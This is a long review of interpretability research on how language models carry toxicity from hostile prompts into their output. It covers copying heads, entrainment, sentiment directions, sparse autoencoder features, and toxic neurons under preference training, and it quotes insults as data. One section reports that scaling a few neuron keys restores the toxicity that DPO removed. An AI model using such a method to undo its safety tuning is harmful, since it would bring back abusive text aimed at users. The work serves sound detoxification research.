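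In GPT-J, attention seems to be the cause. Removing all attention heads after layer 16 raised accuracy on misleading prompts from 37 to 48 per cent, as much as removing the late layers entirely. Removing only the late MLP layers had almost no effect. The pattern was weaker in GPT-2 XL, and removing the late heads did not help in GPT-NeoX, a larger model.

Halawi and colleagues then searched GPT-J for heads that attend from the new item to the labels of earlier items in the same class. If the new item is "beet", such a head attends to the incorrect label "sport" after "tomato", "garlic" and "kale". They call these false induction heads. Ablating the five strongest reduced the accuracy gap between prompts with correct and incorrect labels by an average of 38.9 per cent over 14 datasets, with little loss of accuracy on the correctly labelled prompts. Ablating five random heads barely helped.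 The five false induction heads raised the logit of the wrong label by 6.5 more than the logit of the right one.

The datasets include hate speech, but the model's task was to label it, and nobody measured whether the ablated model wrote less of it. It is also unclear what a critical layer would mean for toxic continuations. In the labelling task, it is the layer where the false label starts to become more probable than the correct one. A prompt ending in "my neighbour" has no correct continuation, so a researcher would need some other comparison, such as the probability of insults after a hostile prompt and after a matched calm one.

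### Contextual entrainment

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Llama See, Llama Do* that models give a higher probability to any token that has already appeared in the context, even a random one. This effect, which they call contextual entrainment, can occur without any match between the current text and earlier text.

They measured it by asking a question such as "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are" with and without something in front of it. For a token t in the added text, the effect is

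Δ(t) = logit(t | context, question) − logit(t | question)

The added text could be a sentence about the same kind of fact ("On the inside, bananas are white"), an unrelated fact, a false statement, or a single random word such as "Promotion". Δ was positive on average for every kind of context in all five models tested, from GPT-2 XL to Llama-2-13b. Without context, these tokens usually had probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.001, and adding context could multiply them by 10 to 100. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones, so meaning influences the size of the effect, but the result for random words shows that the effect can occur without it.

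For the parking prompt, entrainment would make "idiot" more likely from the first token of the continuation onwards, along with "parks" and "spaces". Whether an insult then appears depends on how likely it already was. A tenfold increase has no noticeable effect where "idiot" would be ungrammatical, but it matters after "my neighbour is such an".

Small increases in a word's probability can add up over a continuation. Suppose, as an invented example, that an insult has a probability of 0.1 per cent at each of 20 tokens. It will appear in 2 per cent of continuations, or in 18 per cent if entrainment multiplies its probability by ten at every token. Among 25 continuations of the same prompt, the chance that at least one contains the insult rises from 39 to 99 per cent. Entrainment could therefore raise expected maximum toxicity substantially even if it seldom changes any single word. However,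 Niu and colleagues measured only the first token after a short question, so the increase may fade as the text goes on.

To find the heads responsible, Niu and colleagues gave each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B a switch that sets its output to zero. During the search, the switches could take values between on and off, so the researchers could adjust them by gradient descent, the method also used to train the model. The search rewarded a large difference between the logits of the correct and distracting answers, and penalised switching off many heads.

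For questions about capital cities, it selected 36 heads. Adding the context raised the distracting city's logit by 4.24 in the intact model, but by only 0.14 with those heads turned off. The city's average rank among possible next tokens rose from about 1,757th to 38th when the context was added to the intact model, but reached only 1,290th with the heads off. Turning them off lowered performance on arithmetic, spelling correction and translation by only about 0.2 to 3 percentage points.

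These ablation results separate entrainment from induction less clearly than the results with random words do. A context such as "The capital city of Germany is Moscow" shares several words with a question about Nigeria's capital, and induction heads can match those words. The 36 heads may therefore include both entrainment heads and induction heads.

### Relation-specific or shared heads

Niu and colleagues repeated the search with other kinds of facts and found a different set of heads each time, from 30 heads for the languages of countries to 110 for the makers of products. They concluded that the heads are specific to one kind of fact. If that is right, knowing which heads copy capital cities is little help in finding the heads that copy insults.

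Two studies from 2026 suggest that the sets have more in common. For *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) measured how much more likely a model is to write an entire sentence c if c has already appeared before the question q. They averaged the change in log-probability over the tokens of the sentence:

E = (1/n) Σ [log p(cᵢ | c, q, c₁…cᵢ₋₁) − log p(cᵢ | q, c₁…cᵢ₋₁)]

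The effect appeared across 26 models, for both factual statements and opinions on social and political questions. In six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, E averaged 2.02 for facts, so each token of the sentence became about 7.5 times as likely on average. Much of this may be induction, because from the second token on, the model is continuing a sentence whose beginning it has just repeated.

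Liu and Chu searched for heads separately in 16 relations and kept those found in at least half of the searches. These shared heads made up 2 to 4 per cent of each model's heads. Switching them off reduced E from 2.02 to 1.11, while switching off the same number of random heads left it at 2.01. Switching off heads chosen for a single relation removed nearly all of the effect, but it lowered accuracy on questions without any context by 6.8 percentage points on average, compared with 2.3 for the shared heads.

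*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, by Zheng and Shi (2026), tests the disagreement directly. They used 19 relations in four families, such as attributes of objects and parts of wholes, with prompts like "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". The added sentence reduces the model's preference for "Beijing" over "Tokyo", measured as a difference in logits. They expressed the effect of an ablation as the fraction of that loss it restores:

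R = (preference after ablation − preference before it) / loss caused by the added sentence

Sets of 80 heads from Llama-3.1-8B worked best on the relation used to find them, less well on other relations in the same family, and worst on unrelated ones. Still, the sets overlapped heavily. A set found by searching all relations together had an average R of 1.46, slightly above the 1.40 for heads found on the exact relation. Of its 80 heads, 75 also appeared in at least one of the searches on single relations. Zheng and Shi conclude that the relations share a core of heads, and that each relation and family adds some of its own. They replicated the main experiments on two other models of about 7 billion parameters.

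An R above 1 means that ablation more than restored the lost preference, so the heads must also do something that the distracting sentence didn't trigger. Induction is also harder to exclude here than in the work of Niu and colleagues, because "is" comes before "Tokyo" and also ends the prompt. But for toxicity it doesn't matter much whether the shared heads copy by entrainment, induction or both. Ablating heads found on one kind of fact reduces copying on others, which makes it plausible that these heads also copy insults, though none of the three studies tested this.

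### Model size and instruction tuning

If word copying explains why models follow hostile prompts, the two behaviors should change together as models grow and as developers tune them. The evidence on size is mixed. Liu and Chu found that sentence-level entrainment shrinks slightly in larger models. For opinion statements, it fell from 3.91 in the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to 3.35 in the one with 32 billion. But entrainment grew slightly with size when the context was a false statement about the subject of the question.

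*Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) used the token-level measure and found that larger models were less influenced by false statements in the prompt but more influenced by random words. In the Cerebras-GPT family, between 111 million and 13 billion parameters, the effect of a false statement on the wrong answer's logit fell from 9.69 to 2.30. The effect of a single random word rose from 0.82 to 1.97. A second model family showed the same two trends. Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at copying in general but also better at suppressing a word that conflicts with facts learned in training. The two studies' results on false statements differ, perhaps because this one measured a single wrong answer and the other measured the repetition of an entire sentence.

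The growth in random-word copying fits the stronger influence of toxic prompts on the larger Gopher models, but the decline in sentence copying doesn't. It isn't clear which trend the copying of insults should follow. "Idiot" isn't a random word in a complaint about parking, but it also doesn't contradict any fact the model has learned, so there may be little to suppress. Liu and Chu also report that larger models gave a bigger boost to opinion statements that did *not* appear in the prompt but had a similar subject or style. This trend looks closer to the Gopher result, though exact copying can't produce it.

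Instruction tuning nearly halved expected maximum toxicity after toxic prompts in the models that Waldis and colleagues tested, but it hardly changes sentence-level entrainment. Liu and Chu measured entrainment of 2.11 in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 2.14 in the tuned version. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 1.67 and 1.48. The entrainment results are for factual sentences, and the two studies share only some of their models, but together they suggest that tuning makes models less toxic while leaving ordinary copying largely unchanged. They don't show whether the copying heads still promote "idiot" in a tuned model while other components suppress it, or whether copying was never the main cause of the toxicity.

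### What copying predicts for toxic prompts

If word copying is the main cause, most toxic words in a continuation should also appear in the prompt. Replacing "idiot" in the prompt with "clown" should change which insult the model produces, and a hostile prompt with no toxic words should have little effect. The prompt's influence should be strongest for profanity, where a single word is enough to make a text toxic.

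Gehman and colleagues' swearword counts are consistent with models copying toxic words from the prompt, though this evidence is limited. Waldis and colleagues' results fit that explanation less well. The continuation's score followed the prompt's about as closely for threats as for profanity, even though threats often contain no toxic word to copy.

Zhang and colleagues published some of the highly toxic continuations they read, in which toxicity carries over from the prompt in varied ways. One prompt contains "fuck", and its continuation contains "wtf". Another contains a crude word for a body part, and its continuation uses a synonym. A strict induction head would produce neither, though a concept head might produce both. A third prompt breaks off in the middle of an obscenity, and the model continues with a sexist remark about somebody's girlfriend that repeats no toxic word from the prompt.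 Neither token copying nor synonym copying explains that remark. The examples are a small selection, so they show that new toxic words occur but not how often.

Threats pose a different difficulty for this explanation. After "I know where you park at night", an induction head could repeat "I know where you", and almost any ending would make a second threat, so copying harmless words can help produce toxic text. But copying could not produce "and those brakes are getting old", which is threatening only because of what the prompt implied.

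Copying can amplify toxicity only through repetition. A model that repeats an insult from the prompt three times can produce text more toxic than the prompt, but copying alone can't introduce a harsher insult.

### The missing ablation experiment

No published study appears to have ablated attention heads chosen because they copy, then measured the toxicity of the model's output after toxic prompts.

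The closest experiment is in *Head Pursuit*, by Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025). They collected toxic words from Mistral-7B's responses and searched for attention heads whose outputs were well approximated by combinations of those words' vocabulary vectors. Reversing the sign of the outputs of 32 such heads reduced the number of toxic continuations on RealToxicityPrompts to 66 per cent of its original level. Doing the same to 32 random heads from the same layers raised it to 113 per cent.

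A small number of heads has a large influence on toxicity, but Basile and colleagues chose these heads for the words they promote. That criterion would select both a head that copies "idiot" from the prompt and one that promotes insults whenever the text is hostile. Reversing a head's output also changes the logits more than ablating it does, because a head that raised the logits of toxic words now lowers them. The drop in toxicity therefore overstates how much the heads contributed.

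Two studies from 2026 identify heads linked to toxic text but don't test whether the toxic words came from the prompt. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* selects heads by counting toxic words among the 50 tokens that each head's output most favours on toxic prompts. *CausalDetox* estimates from recorded outputs which heads are both necessary and sufficient for toxic text.

Ablating induction heads would be an awkward way to test whether copying from the prompt makes a model's output toxic. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that ablating more than three of them practically ended Llama-3.1-8B's ability to detect patterns in its prompt, and that such ablations easily break the model. A drop in toxicity could then come from the damage alone. In other models, ablation may leave too much copying intact.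 *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ablated the five strongest induction heads in each of several models, which removed between 3.6 and 63.7 per cent of the benefit they got from repeated text. Where most of the benefit survives, unchanged toxicity would be weak evidence against a role for copying, because the remaining heads could still be copying.

The shared heads that Liu and Chu identified look more suitable, since switching them off halved copying with a small loss of accuracy. An experiment that switches them off would have to count toxic words from the prompt separately from new ones, because a single toxicity score combines the two. If the prompt's "that idiot" became rare in the output but a new insult, "selfish clown", stayed as common as before, then word copying would explain the repeated insult but not the new one.

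## Carrying toxicity forward as a general property of the text

Copying words from the prompt doesn't easily produce a continuation like "selfish clown". Such a continuation is easier to explain if the model represents the text's hostility separately from the words that convey it, and uses that representation when choosing new words.

The account explains the parking prompt in three steps. In the early layers, the model adds a mark to the residual stream at "idiot" that the word is hostile. Attention heads in later layers move this mark to other positions, such as the comma or "neighbour". In the last layers, components at the final position respond to the mark by raising the logits of abusive words in general. Since the mark doesn't encode the word "idiot", replacing "idiot" with "pig" in the prompt should barely change which new insults follow.

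Direct evidence on toxicity is thin for all three steps. The best-studied comparable property is sentiment, meaning whether a text is favourable or unfavourable.

### The sentiment direction

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, studied GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They wrote short positive and negative reviews, such as "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it. Conclusion: This movie is". They then used five methods, including a probe and a difference of means, to compute a sentiment direction from the hidden states at the adjectives. In GPT-2 small the five directions were similar, with cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means identical, compared with at most 0.02 for a random direction.

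The direction also worked on words not used to fit it, and its reading depended on context. In "Don't doubt it", the reading at "doubt" was negative after the first layer of GPT-2 small and positive by the tenth. A similar signal for toxicity could distinguish "only an idiot" from "you're no idiot".

To test whether the model uses the direction, Tigges and colleagues paired positive and negative phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of one-sentence movie reviews. In a single layer of Pythia-1.4b, they swapped only the part of the hidden state that lies along the direction. This reversed the model's classification in 53.5 per cent of cases when they used a method that searches for the direction whose swap changes the output most. Directions from the four simpler methods reversed it in 12 to 17 per cent of cases, and a random direction did so in 0.6 per cent. One direction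 therefore captures much of what the model uses, but how much depends on the method used to find it.

### Storage at commas and names

Tigges and colleagues traced the attention heads involved by working backwards from the output, a procedure they took from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). The procedure mainly uses path patching, which replaces a head's output with its value from the paired prompt, but only in the input to one chosen later component.

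In GPT-2 small, they first found four heads whose direct effect on the final prediction was at least 5 per cent of the difference between the logits of positive and negative words. Three attended mostly to the adjective and the verb, but the fourth attended mostly to "movie" in "This movie is", a word with no sentiment of its own. They then searched for earlier heads that supplied information to this position and found two, which attend from "movie" back to the adjective and the verb. Patching these two changed the logit difference by 7 and 4 per cent. Repeating the search with lower thresholds brought the total to nine heads.

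Pythia-2.8b relied more on such neutral positions. The test stories began with "John hates parties, and avoids them whenever possible", described a second person who loves parties, and ended with "John feels very". Some heads moved information from the comma after "parties" to the second "John" and to "feels", where later heads read it. The researchers froze the attention weights and swapped only the information that heads read at chosen positions. The logit difference between "excited" and "nervous" fell by 38 per cent when they swapped the information at the words before the commas, and by 37 per cent when they swapped it at the commas alone.

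The test on real reviews used only sentences that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100 per cent. Ablating the sentiment direction at every token in every layer reduced accuracy to 62 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the model lost 38 of its 50 points above chance, or 76 per cent. Ablating the direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, which is 36 per cent of the above-chance accuracy and nearly half of the loss from ablating it at every token. Ablating random directions at every token changed the results by less than 1 per cent.

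### From sentiment to toxicity

These experiments make the first two steps of the account plausible for toxicity. If models handle hostility as they handle sentiment, the comma after "spaces" could encode hostility by the time the model reaches "neighbour", and attention heads at "neighbour" could attend to the comma instead of "idiot".

The third step has less support. Most of the test prompts ended by asking for a verdict, for example with "Review Sentiment:". The model processes the commas before it reaches this request, so the request can't be why it stores sentiment there. But the heads that *read* the stored sentiment may do so only when the text calls for a verdict, and a complaint about parking doesn't. The experiment closest to free writing added increasing amounts of the negative direction to GPT-2 small as it completed one glowing review. The completions became steadily more negative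 and mostly stayed coherent. This shows that the direction can influence free text when researchers strengthen it, but not how much it influences the text that follows an ordinary prompt.

Toxicity also differs from strongly negative sentiment. "My father died in March" is sad but not hostile, and an affectionate insult may express positive sentiment. Models may represent threats and profanity along different directions. Tigges and colleagues suspect that their sentiment direction is itself a blend of more specific ones. Nobody appears to have tested whether ablating a toxicity direction only at the punctuation of hostile prompts makes the continuations less hostile.

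Such an experiment might give different results for long and short prompts. When Tigges and colleagues inserted 22 tokens of irrelevant text after each preference in the party stories, the full stops mattered 1.15 times as much as the phrases before them, up from 0.29 times with no insertion. The prompts in RealToxicityPrompts are short, so stored summaries may matter less there than in a long, hostile conversation.

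### Semantic leakage

A verdict on a review is supposed to depend on its sentiment. Models also let prompts influence text that should have nothing to do with them. Given "He likes koalas. His favorite food is", GPT-4o continued with "eucalyptus leaves". Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, named this semantic leakage and measured it with 109 prompts. Each prompt had a control version without the irrelevant concept, here "His favorite food is". An automatic similarity measure then compared both continuations with the word "koalas":

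Leak-Rate = 100 · (pairs where the test continuation is closer + ½ · ties) / all pairs

A model without leakage would score about 50 per cent. The 13 models, three from OpenAI and ten from the Llama family, scored between 67 and 78 per cent on one similarity measure and above 50 per cent on two others.

A concept in a prompt can leak into what a model writes about one person even when the prompt linked it to someone else. *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) tested this with prompts such as "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine models still leaked, and four leaked more than when both sentences were about the same person. If hostility behaves in the same way, an insult aimed at careless drivers could affect how the model describes a neighbour, even when the prompt doesn't connect the two.

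Leakage only partly supports the idea that models carry toxicity forward as a general property of the text, because some leakage comes from the literal meanings of single words in idioms. After a sentence about a woman who "got cold feet", GPT-4o wrote that she had hurt her ankle. A summary of the sentence would mention nervousness but not feet, so "ankle" seems more likely to come from attention heads that copy word meanings. Toxicity may leak both through these heads and as a general property of the text. The Leak-Rate also has no human baseline, and a person who has just read about koalas may think of eucalyptus too. Gonen and colleagues define leakage as a stronger association than natural text would show, but their measure compares a model only with itself.

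Instruction tuning increased leakage in most of the Llama models, raising the Leak-Rate of Llama 3 8B from 69.6 to 78.1 per cent. But tuning reduces toxicity after hostile prompts. If toxicity carries over from the prompt by the same mechanism as harmless concepts such as koalas, tuning must suppress hostile content specifically and leave the mechanism intact.

The effect of model size is uneven. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (Smilga, 2025) tested four tuned Qwen2.5 models on the same prompts and found a Leak-Rate of 69 per cent at 0.5 billion parameters, 75 per cent at 1.5 billion, 83 per cent at 3 billion and 75 per cent at 7 billion. The 3-billion model scored lowest on a second similarity measure. Much of its high Leak-Rate came from repeating the concept, as in a cake with "tangerine orange" icing and candles of the same colour. The smallest models often wrote the same continuation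 regardless of the concept, which leaves little room for leakage.

### Themes that models were told to hide

Leakage can persist even when the model avoids the word. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave seven large models, five of them commercial, a secret word and told them not to mention or hint at it. Each model then wrote stories of about 450 words. A guesser, by default the same model, saw two stories and had to pick the one written with a given secret, so chance was 50 per cent.

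No story contained its secret word, but the word shaped settings and imagery, so a guesser still picked the right story between 64 and 79 per cent of the time for five models. When the secret word was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. When the models were told more strictly to avoid every association, most of these rates fell well below 50 per cent, because the models wrote so far from the secret word that the guesser usually picked the other story. Under this instruction, Opus avoided "patience" by writing about a man who smashes a plate and drives too fast.

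These results are good evidence that prompt content can influence hundreds of words even when the model never copies the word itself. But "your secret word is" presents the word as important, and a prompt may not present a passing insult that way. Short jokes showed no leakage, partly because several models told stock jokes whatever the secret was.

In this test, Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leakage, while one with 70 billion reached 84 per cent. Gemma 3 models rose from 59 per cent at 4 billion parameters to 83 or 84 per cent at 12 and 27 billion. Small models can still leak, as the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 clearly did on the shorter prompts of Gonen and colleagues. This test is harder because it requires writing a long story while keeping a secret, and a small model may also be poor at guessing the secret.

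Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, used probes to look for forbidden concepts inside Llama-3.1-8B. At the last token, the difference in how readable the concept was between prompts with and without it was largest at layer 3 and shrank in deeper layers. Averaged over all tokens, the difference stayed large through most of the network. Some of this is to be expected, because the average includes the tokens that name the concept. Probes could still read the concept when the instruction described it without naming it. However, the probes can't establish whether the readable concept shaped the text.

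### Features that respond to toxicity and features that produce it

The same doubt applies to any internal signal of toxicity. Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to study the difference between responding to a property and producing it. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few vectors, chosen from many thousands. Each vector has a rule for when it is active, and the vector and rule together are called a feature.

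Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which respond to patterns in the text the model reads, from output features, which change the text it generates. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that score highest when its vector is multiplied by the unembedding matrix. A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they amplified the feature while the model processed the prompt "In my experience," and measured how much the listed tokens rose in probability and rank.

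Among 100 features scored from every layer of two Gemma-2 models, those in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern was reversed, and few features scored high on both. One feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary". Amplifying it strongly produced "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary", rather than text about primary things. A feature in layer 22 with a high output score made the model write a normal sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

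Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, derive a similar division from the weights alone. For a feature with reading vector e and writing vector d, they compute two scores for each token:

recognition = e · W_E[token]  
prediction = W_U[token] · LN(d)

W_E holds the vectors that tokens have when they enter the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, features that respond to a coherent group of tokens were common in the first layers and almost absent after the first third. Features that predict such a group were rare at first but made up over half of the features in the last layer. The Gemma-2 models didn't show this pattern. They use the same vectors for reading and predicting tokens, so a feature that responds to a word can look as if it also promotes that word. An intervention like the one by Arad and colleagues is therefore safer evidence of what a feature promotes than its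 weights alone.

A feature that fires on "idiot", "scum" and "moron" might therefore detect toxicity very well but have no direct effect on the next word. Detecting toxicity can be useful to a model even when it doesn't continue it. After a quoted insult, human writing often turns to an apology or a complaint, and a tuned model may need to recognise abuse to decline. In both cases the detector would be active while the output stayed polite. The candidates for producing toxic words sit later in the network and include MLP neurons whose value vectors favour such words, though *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) reports that adjusting these neurons alone lowers toxicity only a little.

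A detector can still contribute indirectly. Liu and Deng found features that mainly affect where the next layer's heads attend. At the median, removing a feature that attracts attention changed how much later positions attended to its position by 9 to 37 times as much as removing a comparable feature. A toxicity feature of this kind at "idiot" could cause heads at "neighbour" to read that position. It would then be a necessary part of the mechanism despite its low output score, so a high output score isn't a complete test of whether a feature matters for toxicity.

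### A tracing experiment

Activation patching could test all three steps on toxicity itself. The design needs pairs of prompts that match in length and structure, for example:

- hostile: "Only an idiot parks across two spaces, and my neighbour is such a"
- neutral: "Only a visitor parks across two spaces, and my neighbour is such a"

The added words "is such a" allow an insult as the next word but rule out "idiot", which would need "an". Swapping words in the prompt is better than adding random noise to it. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), the two methods identified mostly different attention heads in GPT-2 small on a task about comparing years.

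The outcome T is the total probability of all toxic words on a list that excludes every word in either prompt. A researcher patches the hidden state from the hostile run into the neutral run, one position and layer at a time, and computes the share of the difference that each patch restores:

F = (T patched − T neutral) / (T hostile − T neutral)

Suppose new toxic words have a total probability of 4 per cent after the neutral prompt, 20 per cent after the hostile one and 12 per cent after a patch. Then F is 0.5. If each word and the comma is one token, each prompt has 14 positions. The first is identical in both runs, which leaves 13 positions to patch in each of GPT-2 medium's 24 layers, or 312 patches per pair of prompts. The researcher would average F over many pairs.

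Two results would appear under any account, so they can't help distinguish between accounts. Patching "idiot" before the first layer mostly restores the hostile prompt, so F must be high. Patching the final position after the last layer gives F = 1, since that state alone determines the next word. The useful evidence is how the effect moves from "idiot" to the final position across the layers in between.

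| Result | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| The hostile prompt raises T no more than the neutral one | There is no general signal to trace, and copying may be enough |
| F falls at "idiot" and rises at the final position in the same layers, with little effect in between | Heads read the insult directly |
| F is high at the comma or "neighbour" in middle layers | The model stores the signal at neutral tokens on the way |
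| A probe reads toxicity at the comma, but F is near zero there | The model registers toxicity at the comma without using it for the next word |
| No single position has much effect, but patching several together does | The signal is spread over positions |

A high F at the comma still wouldn't show what the comma encodes. Patching from a second hostile prompt, "Only a pig parks across two spaces", would help to determine this. If the comma encodes the meaning of a word, the "idiot" prompt should favour new insults about stupidity and the "pig" prompt insults about filth or greed. If it encodes hostility in general, both should favour roughly the same mixture. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses a similar control, in which the source prompt follows the same rule with different tokens. An effect that survives this change can't depend on the tokens. As before,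 a source prompt that is just as informal and agitated but not hostile would show whether the comma encodes only tone.

To test the second step by itself, the researcher can patch only what attention heads move from "idiot" to the comma. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) does this for words like "not". It restricts the sum over positions in the attention formula to the chosen tokens and swaps that part between runs. An effect from this patch could mean that the heads carry different information from the word or that they attend to it more strongly.

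Finally, the patch can replace only the part of the comma's state that lies along a toxicity direction r̂:

h patched = h neutral + ((h hostile − h neutral) · r̂) r̂

In the movie reviews, Tigges and colleagues reversed 97 per cent of GPT-2 small's predictions by patching all of the heads' input from the adjective and verb, and 58.3 per cent by patching only the part along the sentiment direction. A similar proportion for toxicity would mean that much of what the comma passes on is a single general signal. If only the full patch worked, the comma would be passing on something the toxicity direction doesn't capture, perhaps the topic, the meaning of the insult or a kind of hostility with its own direction.

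## The components that turn a toxic context into toxic words

Information in the hidden states at the end of a hostile prompt can make the continuation toxic only if some component turns it into higher logits for abusive words. Most research on this step concerns the MLP layers, because researchers can split an MLP layer's output into thousands of separate contributions and see which words each one promotes.

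### Neurons that promote toxic words

Leaving out the constants b₁ and b₂ from the earlier formula, an MLP layer computes

output = Σ mᵢvᵢ, where mᵢ = f(h·kᵢ)

The sum runs over the layer's neurons, and GPT-2 medium has 4,096 in each of its 24 layers. Each neuron has a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ, which are the same for every text. The hidden state h changes with the text and already includes the output of the same layer's attention heads. If the dot product of h and kᵢ is large, the neuron's activation mᵢ is high, and the neuron adds a large multiple of vᵢ to the residual stream.

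In 2022, Mor Geva and others showed that value vectors tend to promote words that belong to one concept. Building on that work, Lee and colleagues interpret a value vector by taking its dot product with each word's vocabulary vector u. Apart from the final rescaling, a neuron's direct contribution to a word's logit is mᵢ(u·vᵢ). Since u·vᵢ is fixed, the prompt can affect this contribution only through mᵢ.

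Suppose, with invented numbers, that the text has reached "my neighbour is such a" and that u·v is 0.5 for one neuron and the word "clown". After the hostile prompt, h·k is 3, so the activation is about 3 and the neuron adds 1.5 to the logit, which multiplies the odds of "clown" by about 4.5. After the calm prompt, h·k is −1, so the activation is −0.16 and the neuron lowers the logit slightly. The hostile prompt can have this effect without containing "clown", because the link to that word is in the neuron's value vector.

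To find such neurons in GPT-2 medium, Lee and colleagues compared all 98,304 value vectors with the direction of their toxicity probe, the one they had trained on online comments. They kept the 128 vectors with the highest cosine similarity. Some of these promote obscenities, but others promote contempt or moral condemnation:

| Neuron | Words its value vector promotes most |
|---|---|
| Layer 12, no. 771 | delusional, hypocritical, arrogant, nonsense |
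| Layer 16, no. 255 | disgrace, shameful, coward, unacceptable |
| Layer 18, no. 2669 | whining, idiots, stupid, smug |
| Layer 19, no. 770 | shit, crap, garbage, trash |

They also applied singular value decomposition to the 128 vectors to find a few directions that together account for most of the set. The first direction corresponded to general insults and obscenities, the second to sexual acts, and the third to sexual words mostly about women. The probe combines these into one direction.

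Subtracting the value vector of neuron 770 from the last layer during generation lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305. Subtracting the first of the decomposed directions lowered it to 0.268, close to the 0.245 from subtracting the probe's direction. The researchers subtracted one vector at a time, never all 128 together. As with the probe's direction, the result doesn't show where the original toxicity came from, because they subtracted the vector at every token, whether or not neuron 770 was active there.

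Lee and colleagues also made a measurement closer to the model's normal operation. For 295 prompts after which GPT-2's next word was "shit", they used the logit lens to track that word's probability through the layers. The largest increases all came at MLP layers, not at attention heads.

### How preference training avoids the toxic neurons

Lee and colleagues then asked what happens to these neurons when developers train a model to be less toxic. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), in which each training example has a prompt, a preferred continuation y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻. Training minimises

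loss = −log S(β·log[p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)] − β·log[p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻)])

where p is the probability under the model in training, p₀ the probability under the original model, S the logistic function and β a constant. The loss falls as the preferred continuation becomes more likely than it was originally and the rejected one less likely.

The training set had 24,576 pairs, with sentences from Wikipedia as prompts. GPT-2 generated the preferred continuations normally. For the rejected ones, the researchers used their probe to steer its hidden states towards toxicity during generation. After training, the average toxicity score on the extreme prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

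The weights had hardly changed. Every parameter matrix had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, and the toxic value vectors still promoted the same words, but the toxic neurons were less active on the same prompts. Lee and colleagues traced this to a small shift in the residual stream that reduced its product with the toxic neurons' keys.

The shift comes from tiny changes to many value vectors in earlier layers, most of which point in the opposite direction to the shift. They still produce it because GPT-2's activation function gives an inactive neuron a slightly negative activation instead of zero. Multiplying a vector by a negative number reverses its direction, so thousands of inactive neurons together push the residual stream away from the toxic keys.

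If the toxic neurons are intact but bypassed, it should be easy to reactivate them. Lee and colleagues multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten, which makes them respond far more strongly to the same hidden states. The toxicity score returned to 0.458, and perplexity on ordinary text stayed the same. They concluded that DPO leaves the ability to write toxic text in place and trains the model to bypass it.

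### How much of the reduction the toxic neurons explain

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* confirms that the weights barely change but disputes the importance of the toxic neurons. The researchers trained four models with the same pairs and used activation patching to isolate the neurons' effect. They ran the original model with the activations of chosen neurons fixed at their average values in the DPO-trained version. If DPO works mainly by quietening toxic neurons, this change alone should make the original model nearly as mild as the trained one. The share of the reduction it explains is

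(T original − T patched) / (T original − T DPO)

where T is the average toxicity score, here from Detoxify. For the 256 value vectors closest to the probe, the share was 24 per cent in GPT-2 medium, 16.5 per cent in Mistral-7B, 3 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5 per cent in Gemma-2-2B. A stricter selection kept only neurons with a recognisably toxic word among the ten they promote most. This left between 3 and 59 neurons per model, which explained between 0.4 and 20 per cent.

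The paper describes toxic neurons as fewer than 0.05 per cent of the total, but that can't apply to the larger sets, since 256 neurons are about 0.26 per cent of those in GPT-2 medium. The conclusion doesn't depend on this figure. The original models stayed almost as toxic after patching. Too gentle a patch doesn't explain this small effect, because fixing an activation at a constant value removes every peak that a hostile context would have caused.

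To see where the rest of the reduction comes from, the researchers measured how much each neuron pushes the residual stream along the probe's direction ŵ, which is m(v·ŵ). DPO can lower this product in four ways, depending on which way the value vector points and on the sign of the activation:

| Value vector | Activation before DPO | Change that lowers toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | Positive | Activation falls |
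| Towards toxicity | Negative | Activation becomes more negative |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | Activation rises |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Activation moves closer to zero |

In the last row, the neuron's value vector points away from toxicity, but its negative activation reverses the push. If v·ŵ is −1 and the activation is −0.10, the neuron pushes towards toxicity by 0.10. If DPO moves the activation to −0.05, the push halves. Each change is tiny, but about half of the neurons that helped lower toxicity in GPT-2 medium were of this type. Only 7 per cent were of the type in the first row, the only type Lee and colleagues considered. In Llama-3.1-8B, the four types were almost equally common.

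Patching all four types at once reproduced most or all of the reduction:

| Model | Original | 256 toxic neurons patched | All four types patched | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
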